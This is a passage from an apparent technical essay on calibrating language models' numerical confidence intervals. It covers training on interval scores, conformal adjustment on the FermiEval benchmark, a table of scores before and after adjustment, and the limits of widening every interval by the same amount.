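The interval score penalizes an interval that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same amount. If the pattern Tan and colleagues found also applies to intervals, imperfect training would tend to leave them slightly too wide, which would be less harmful than models' current mistake of making them too narrow.

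Training on a narrow range of subjects would probably not be enough. Damani and colleagues found much larger calibration errors on new kinds of question than on HotpotQA, and intervals may transfer even less well. A confidence always lies between 0% and 100%, but a sensible interval width might be 20 years for a historical date and several million people for a population. Training on logarithms, which Qin and Andriushchenko use in scoring, would make widths more comparable for positive quantities, but the model would still have to learn how accurate its estimate of each quantity is likely to be.

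### Widening intervals after the fact

Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage of three commercial models' intervals on FermiEval without training the models. They used conformal adjustment, which widens every new interval by an amount calculated from earlier misses.

FermiEval measures answers in powers of ten, so if a model's interval runs from 10^4 to 10^6 and the listed answer is 10^9, the distance is 3. If all 500 of the benchmark's training questions are held out for the adjustment, the method ranks their distances and uses the 451st smallest for 90% intervals. If the 451st distance were 3, every test interval would grow by three powers of ten at each end, and an interval from 10^4 to 10^6 would become 10^1 to 10^9. The method uses the 496th smallest distance for 99% intervals and the largest for 99.8% intervals. At 99.8%, one bad miss or one mistake in the answer key would therefore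 determine how much every interval widens.

After the adjustment, coverage was close to the nominal level for all three models. The average interval scores also improved:

| Nominal level | Average score before | Average score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% improvement that Epstein and colleagues highlight matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level, where the score fell from 237.6 to 109.0. The conformally adjusted intervals also did better at all three levels than the intervals they built from that model's token probabilities.

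The restored coverage is unsurprising because the method guarantees it on average when the held-out and test questions come from the same source. With 500 held-out questions, chance would usually move the coverage of an adjusted 90% interval by no more than about three points. The score is better evidence that the adjustment helped, because it also penalizes the added width.

The adjusted intervals may still have been too wide to be useful. GPT-4o-mini's score at the 90% level was 20.8 after the adjustment. If 10% of the answers fell outside its intervals, by an average of five powers of ten, those misses would account for 10 of the 20.8 points. The average interval would then span almost 11 powers of ten, roughly the range from one person to ten times the world's population.

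At the 99% level, even if misses averaged 20 powers of ten, they would account for only 40 of the 109 points, leaving an average interval width of 69 powers of ten. So either the intervals were enormous or a few answers lay extremely far outside them. A model able to predict which questions it was likely to get badly wrong could have given wide intervals on those and narrower ones on the rest.

Conformal adjustment can't supply that knowledge, because it moves the bounds by the same amount on every question. If a model's intervals are equally wide for the number of seats in a stadium and the number of atoms in a star, they will still be equally wide afterwards. Training on a proper score could in principle teach a model to distinguish such questions, and adjustment could then correct any remaining shortfall in coverage. Park and colleagues report low coverage errors from a similar combination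 of training and recalibration.

FermiEval's held-out and test questions are both Science Olympiad estimation problems, so the guarantee of coverage applies to them. But chatbot users ask about many kinds of quantities, and an adjustment that suits one kind can be absurd for another. If a model's interval for the year of the first hot air balloon flight were 1780 to 1790, moving each bound outwards by three powers of ten would give an interval from about the year 2 to the year 1,790,000.
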